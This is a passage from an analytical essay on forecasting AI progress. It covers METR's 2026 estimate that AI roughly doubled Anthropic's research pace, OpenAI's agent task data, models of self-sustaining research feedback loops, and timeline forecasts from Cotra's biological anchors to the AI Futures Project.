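Until 2026, this argument relied on data from before AI did much AI research. That has begun to change. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed outside view of how much AI is speeding up work at a leading company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

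METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had become "around twice" as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure close to 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. Several of the data points behind the higher estimate come from models that Anthropic had not released.

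The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news-site summary of METR's findings, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

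#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. If so, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's staff described early signs that it might soon. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto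 freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Some of the gap between 12 and 2 probably comes from exaggeration. But if the polls are even half right, most of the extra individual output is not producing faster progress. One would expect this if the pace depends heavily on something other than labour, such as compute for experiments or slow human decisions.

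#### Why this is no test of fixed hardware

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute kept growing, and METR found only that its growth did not speed up. Anthropic's total spending on compute, which also covers experiments and the AI systems that assisted the researchers, has been quadrupling every year.

As a rough calculation, suppose training compute grew 5-fold a year throughout and algorithms used to add another 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about 60% of the growth in effective compute in the earlier period. Suppose also that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. If the index now rises 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at the same rate, all of the acceleration has to come from the other 40%. Algorithms, data and everything else would have to be improving about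 3.2 times as fast as before on the logarithmic scale, which means multiplying effective compute roughly 34-fold a year.

That would be startling, because it is far above most central estimates of algorithmic progress, though within several of their error bars. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives a gain of only about 9-fold a year.

If algorithms could improve 34-fold a year while hardware stood still, capability would rise about 1.3 times as fast as it did before the acceleration. The data don't show that they could, because the researchers who made these gains had more compute for experiments each month than the month before, and METR's measurements can't show what they would have found without that growth.

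METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It said that its view of these limits had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in its conclusion. Even if nothing limits progress severely while compute is growing, a severe bottleneck could appear if that growth stopped.

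#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the numbers most relevant to r. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

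The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the period used for comparison, may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if automating more research tasks was already speeding up progress further when METR finished.

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In an August report, the company said it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga (2026). METR compared the public and private versions of the report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

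Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". If that report includes measurements of efficiency at constant compute, it could answer some of the questions METR's redacted version leaves open.

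Mowshowitz wrote that he had expected something like this result, while METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The new estimate is well above his range, although the low end of METR's uncertainty range meets the top of his.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, coding agents used by the company's researchers completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

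Success varied a great deal with the kind of work:

| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

This uneven success limits how much automation can speed up the whole process. If agents made 80% of a project instantaneous and left the other 20% untouched, the project would go only five times as fast. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

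The success rates for March and October may not be comparable, because researchers give agents different tasks as the agents improve. The figures understate the improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. This testimony is limited, but it fits METR's account of AI as an assistant.

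OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% faster, far less than the near-doubling at Anthropic. The comparison is loose because the periods and the versions of the index differ, but it suggests that heavy use of agents doesn't automatically double a company's rate of progress.

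#### Agents need chips too

The work agents do for the average OpenAI researcher has grown 11-fold, from half an agent-workday (eight hours of continuous running) a day to 5.7. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth.

OpenAI could expand this workforce so quickly because it was both adding chips and improving its models. On fixed hardware, extra agents would require more efficient models or chips taken from other uses. A company that moved a tenth of its chips from experiments to agents would gain AI labour but have less compute for testing what that labour produced. The usual models of a software intelligence explosion capture this trade-off only if they include both uses of compute.

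In a survey, 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. They were evidently more reluctant to give up compute than staff, which suggests that compute is already the scarcer input. But the choice was hypothetical and covered only a short period, and researchers might also find it easier to imagine a team with fewer people than one with fewer chips.

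The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI said the increase coincided with wider use of Codex and greater availability of compute. Labour and hardware therefore grew together, as they did at Anthropic. OpenAI also said compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

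### When the loop sustains itself

METR's figures show that AI is speeding up AI research, but that alone does not make the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They point out that full automation does not guarantee this, though I. J. Good thought it did. Even if AI does all the research, progress can slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

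One model adds up two effects of a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency on the rate at which researchers find further improvements. The first is direct: past discoveries may make new ones easier, or may use up the easy ones. The second, called the core feedback loop, is that more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds improvements faster. The strength of this loop is the product of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together raise that rate by more than 1%.

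The earlier condition is a special case of this one. In the simple model with fixed hardware, the direct effect is 1 − 1/r, and the core loop has a strength of 1 when AI does all the research and its workforce grows in step with efficiency. If r is 1.2, the direct effect is 0.17 and the total is 1.17, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the direct effect is −0.43 and the total is 0.57, so progress slows. But if r is 1.2 and a shortage of compute for experiments cuts the strength of the core loop to 0.6, the total falls to 0.77, and progress slows even though r is above 1.

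Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI can already sustain its own progress without growth in compute or human labour. By their calculation, each one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a figure of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that level, AI speeds up progress, but the effect would fade if compute and human labour stopped growing.

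The calculation is rough, as the paper says. The 9% comes from reports of how much engineers gain from AI, and METR's experience with Anthropic's polls shows how hard such reports are to interpret. If engineers overestimate their gains, the true figure is lower and the loop is further from sustaining itself. But the paper appeared in September, before METR's assessment, and found that the return from each point had been rising. It does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

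Even after the loop crosses the threshold, its links can weaken. It might sustain itself for a year while AI works through improvements that need only small experiments to test, then stall when the remaining ones need large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat such a spurt as important in its own right. It could be decisive for a ten-year forecast, since a single spurt might be enough to reach human-level AI or might end just short of it.

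The loop might also produce narrower progress than the argument for superintelligence requires. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without improving as fast at work whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues call the first ability narrow and the second broad, and the loop can continue with narrow ability alone. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's task data measure narrow ability much better than broad ability, so they could show a sharp acceleration even if progress towards Bostrom's "practically every field" sped up much less.

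The assumption of fixed hardware is also artificial. If AI raised economic output, companies could spend some of the proceeds on more chips, which would ease the shortage of compute for experiments. This wider feedback loop is slower, because factories and power stations take years to build, but it could keep progress going where software improvements alone would peter out.

Companies already hold much of the data needed to judge how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their laboratories, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw Anthropic's figures on algorithmic efficiency during its 11 weeks there, but Anthropic removed METR's estimates from the published version.

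## Forecasts that combine hardware and algorithms, and how they have held up

To turn growth rates for hardware and algorithms into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute is enough. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the best-known attempt to estimate that amount in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as a single trained model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition sets no level of ability, it does not correspond exactly to human-level AI or superintelligence.

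Epoch AI's illustrated summary of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report splits her forecast into two questions. The first is how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The second is when a developer could afford to train one, as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve. Algorithmic progress enters only the second question, where it steadily reduces the compute needed from the fixed 2020 estimate.

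### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra took the brain as proof that a finite amount of training can produce general intelligence. But it isn't obvious what counts as a brain's training, so she assigned weights to six possible answers.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
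| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Like the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Like the short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

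She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that judges whether a sentence is true can get feedback after one sentence, but one that manages a company might need months. Longer horizons increase the computation needed for training, by about 300-fold from the short horizon to the medium one. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest uncertainty in her estimate.

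The lowest and highest anchors required bold assumptions. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, Epoch AI gives a starting figure of about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low, because engineers' inventions are rarely as efficient as nature's and because it would have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was trained with enough compute to be transformative.

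The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, but the lowest and highest, lifetime and evolution, hardly affect the median. If the anchors' ranges did not overlap, 30% of the weight would lie below the medium-horizon range of about 10^33 to 10^36 FLOP, and another 30% would lie inside it. The median would then fall two thirds of the way through that range, near 10^35 FLOP. Dropping the lifetime and evolution anchors would lower it only to about 6 × 10^34 FLOP.

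### From a requirement to a date

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

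A simplified version of Cotra's model, with a single requirement of 10^35 FLOP, comes fairly close to the median of her full model. The calculation starts with Grok 4 in July 2025, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million to train. If algorithms had improved 1.3× a year since 2020, that run was equivalent to 5 × 10^26 × 1.3^5 ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so effective compute still had to grow about 54 million times. Cotra assumes that each year spending grows 1.41×, computation per dollar 1.32× and algorithmic efficiency 1.3×, which multiply to 2.4×. After 18 years, spending reaches its ceiling of roughly $300 billion and growth in effective compute drops to 1.7× a year. The model reaches the requirement after 21 years, in 2046, about six years before the full model's median.

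### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, depends on the algorithm, which nobody has yet. The brain's compute reflects the brain's own algorithm, so forecasters can't use it to predict when a machine that works differently will arrive. On this view, averaging six anchors doesn't help, because there is no reason to think any of them is connected to the right answer.

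One of his examples, quoted in the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, concerns the game of Go. If algorithms halve the compute requirement every few years, somebody with the technology of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program of 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers were just starting to publish ways of training networks with several layers, so they had no less efficient version of AlphaGo to run on a bigger machine. At a faster measured rate of progress, 3× a year, the factor would be 59,000, but a researcher in 2006 with 59,000 times the hardware would still have lacked the method.

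In Yudkowsky's essay, which is partly a dialogue, a character called OpenPhil claims that the field has now found the paradigm that will produce AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's argument did not depend on this claim. Cotra had written that her median could be useful even if transformative AI came "through a very different path". Training one giant model is a brute-force approach, and researchers would probably have found something cheaper by the time it became affordable, so her date could serve as a soft upper bound.

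On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky also highlighted conclusions that need fewer assumptions: AI models would probably become comparable to the brain in size within a decade or so, and if the trends held, even some of the most demanding anchors would become affordable this century.

This is a reasonable defence of a forecast about the century, but it gives little support to a forecast about the decade, because a soft upper bound in the 2050s is compatible with arrival in 2028 or 2048. The bound also depends on the assumption that brute force would eventually work, which Yudkowsky disputed.

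### What the model got right and wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defended most of Cotra's method but concluded that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He argued that AI had improved through more compute, and that developers could still measure the gains from better methods as a multiple of compute. He has a stake in the subject because he co-wrote a well-known forecast of much earlier dates.

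Alexander relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared forecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Crox found that effective compute was growing 10.7× a year. Physical training compute was growing 3.6×, through higher spending, cheaper computation and longer training runs, and algorithms were improving 3.0× (the product differs slightly because of rounding). Cotra had left out the length of training runs. Alexander judged that she came close on spending and price, but her figure for algorithms was only about 1.3×.

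Putting the corrected rate into the simplified model shows how much this one number matters.

| Growth in physical compute | Date with algorithms at 1.3× a year | Date with algorithms at 3× a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 2046 | 2033 | 13 years |
| 3.6× a year | 2037 | 2031 | 6 years |

If algorithms improve 3× a year, five years of progress make Grok 4 equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, instead of 1.9 × 10^27, and the remaining gap also closes faster. The error matters less when hardware grows quickly, because algorithmic progress then has fewer years to compound. The correction is itself uncertain. The low end of the range in the study that produced the 3× figure is 1.5× a year, and at that rate the date under Cotra's hardware assumptions would be 2042.

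In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7× a year for image recognition. She lowered it because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, and such a model might need advances in several areas at once. If she had used their figure unchanged, the simplified model would give a date of about 2040, so roughly half of the 13-year error came from her source and half from her adjustment.

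Alexander blames the easy target in Hernandez and Brown's study, though the evidence that algorithms improve faster on harder targets is noisy. A follow-up on Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra by saying that the study she used was the only one available on algorithmic progress. Another was Grace's review of six domains, which Cotra knew of but chose not to examine in detail.

These comparisons test the growth rates but not how much compute is required. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it still has to go, but this is a subjective impression. Assuming algorithms improve 3× a year, Grok 4 had already passed the lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, and it did not bring about a new industrial revolution. If effective compute kept growing 10.7× a year, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2030 and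 the long-horizon anchor in 2033. Passing the long-horizon anchor would take a physical run of about 10^31 FLOP, and delays between chips may already be a serious limit at that size.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same rate whether people or AI do the research. In Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), AI can do a growing share of the tasks in the economy and in research as effective compute rises, which speeds up further progress in both chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

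Davidson also replaced the single threshold with a range. In his central case, an AI that can do every job needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of one that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 10.7× a year, crossing that gap would take nearly four years even without help from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's earlier review of his report, Davidson expected it to take about three years, and clearly superhuman AI to follow within a year.

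That last year is Davidson's estimate of the gap between an AI that could do all human jobs and superintelligence, so it quantifies the succession premise. If he is right, such an AI would have to exist by the end of 2035 for superintelligence to arrive by the deadline. The estimate depends on how strongly AI labour speeds up research, for which there was almost no direct evidence in 2023. This speed-up also cannot explain why Cotra's date now looks too late, because self-improvement had barely begun to have effects, as Alexander noted in February 2026.

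### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite about research. In their main model, algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments, so neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They chose this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

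They forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes half the time. They wrote

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, A the quality of the algorithms, C the training compute and F an unspecified function. The growth of A depends on experimental compute, E, and on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment period of some months, A settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E. Time horizons and research compute had both grown at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the model, this can happen only if F is a power law, so that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

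They estimate that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454%. Using a figure from earlier work on OpenAI, they also estimate that a 1% rise in experimental compute eventually improves algorithms by about 0.95%. Together, these estimates imply that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold, and if compute only doubles, it grows 1.8-fold.

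To check the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes. They call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive, because the evidence comes from only two families and the lines flatten slightly at the top.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, which stay near the old trend until about 2028 and then slow. Agents that can do one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Easy milestones come while compute is still growing fast, so the slowdown mostly delays the hard ones. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would grow, and even agents that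 can do one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But this calculation assumes that staff grows 1.6× a year, and a workforce of AI agents could grow many times faster. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, and that substantial automation of AI research would speed it up once agents could handle tasks of tens of hours.

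The proportional rule soon fit the data less well. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as before, although compute was not growing any faster. After two years at that pace, they were about ten times longer than the old trend would have made them. The essay attributes much of the speedup to the expansion of reinforcement learning from a very small base, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of training compute. If so, the rule may still describe the long run but miss a one-off gain worth about two years of progress at the old pace. Commenters on the essay add that the acceleration was much less clear for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time.

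### Ten years of combined growth

The next table shows how many times larger effective compute would be in December 2036 than in December 2026. The upper row assumes that physical training compute grows at the recent rate of chip sales, and the lower row assumes flat spending on steadily improving chips.

| Growth in physical compute | No algorithmic progress | Algorithms at 3× a year | Algorithms at 6× a year |
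|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 9,500× | 560 million× | 580 billion× |
| 1.3× a year | 14× | 810,000× | 830 million× |

Algorithms matter more than hardware in most of this table. Flat hardware spending with algorithms improving 6× a year gives more growth than fast hardware growth with algorithms improving 3× a year. Over the coming decade, algorithmic progress could therefore matter more than hardware, and it is also less certain, although the argument from computing power usually treats hardware as the main thing to forecast.

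The table gives no dates because a date also requires a threshold for human-level AI. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the wait would depend on that threshold as follows.

| Requirement, as a multiple of today's effective compute | Wait with hardware at 2.5× a year | Wait with hardware at 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 million× | 6.9 years | 10.2 years |
| 1 billion× | 10.3 years | 15.2 years |

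Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of 10^13, far more than the growth in any cell of the first table. So even if we knew both growth rates exactly, we could not determine the date. Superintelligence would require crossing a second, higher threshold, about which there is even less evidence.

The tables also vary hardware and algorithms as if they were independent, which is doubtful. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, slow hardware growth means slow algorithmic progress. With their 0.95 figure, effective compute would grow about 58-million-fold in ten years if hardware grew 2.5× a year, but only about 170-fold if it grew 1.3× a year. The cell that combines flat spending with algorithms improving 6× a year would then be impossible. It becomes plausible only if AI researchers don't need more compute for experiments.

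### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute, but it extrapolates from how useful AI already is rather than basing its threshold on the brain. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

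The AI Futures Project's August update describes the group's favourite method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1× was doubling every five months, and that a 20× speedup corresponds to an automated coder. On those guesses, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If the present speedup is only 1.04×, which he treats as about the lowest plausible value, the gain starts at 0.04 and needs almost nine doublings, which moves the arrival to 2030.

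Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased. The estimate of how fast the speedup is growing also relies on surveys of Anthropic's employees, a kind of evidence METR considers very weak. The group now thinks that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

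In this model, growth in compute and human labour slows in later years, as an AI Futures Project author explained to a reader, while automation speeds up algorithmic progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events were moving at 65% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario. At that pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and labour moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The slowdown therefore delays this jump by about a year or less, whereas it delays hard milestones by four to seven years for Whitfill and colleagues, mainly because the jump comes before most of the slowdown.

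The group's dates have moved a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027, which was the group's most likely year, though their medians were later. In January 2026 the group's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays The Guardian. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group put the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. A model whose output shifts by years within a few months can still be well calibrated, but its median is not a firm date.

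METR's November report on Anthropic led other forecasters to shorten their timelines. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. His probability for superintelligence comes from HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Kokotajlo's comes from an October interview in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but thinks it a mistake to plan as though it could not happen.

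| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Compute and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI Futures Project author, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Compute growth slows, AI speeds up algorithms, nobody deliberately slows down |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Human-level AI | Median about 2029 | Rapid scaling lasts a few more years, reinforcement learning soon gives less |
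| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | Under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 | AI speeds up algorithms, nobody deliberately slows down |
| Kokotajlo, October 2026 | Superintelligence | About 50% by 2029 | As for the AI Futures Project |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Present pace continues, AI speeds up algorithms |

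The milestones require different abilities. An automated coder might still have poor judgement about which experiments to run, and an AI that fully automates AI research might be weak at work whose results are hard to check. Christiano means a system far beyond human abilities and powerful enough to overthrow a government. That is closer to Bostrom's definition, but it doesn't require superiority in practically every field.

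Nearly all the early dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. None of these forecasters gets 2028 or 2029 by predicting when hardware will reach a fixed requirement. Computing power still matters in their forecasts, but they expect much of the acceleration to come from algorithms. If AI labour turns out to be a poor substitute for computing power for experiments, all their dates would move later.

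Ramez Naam thinks the measurements behind these forecasts are already misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real research is messier.

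Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the fastest acceleration, because Anthropic has published less. But his comparison is still directly relevant to the forecasts in the table. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that agents would handle tasks that take a person six months by early 2028 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing just under half of the real research tasks that take a person two to four hours.
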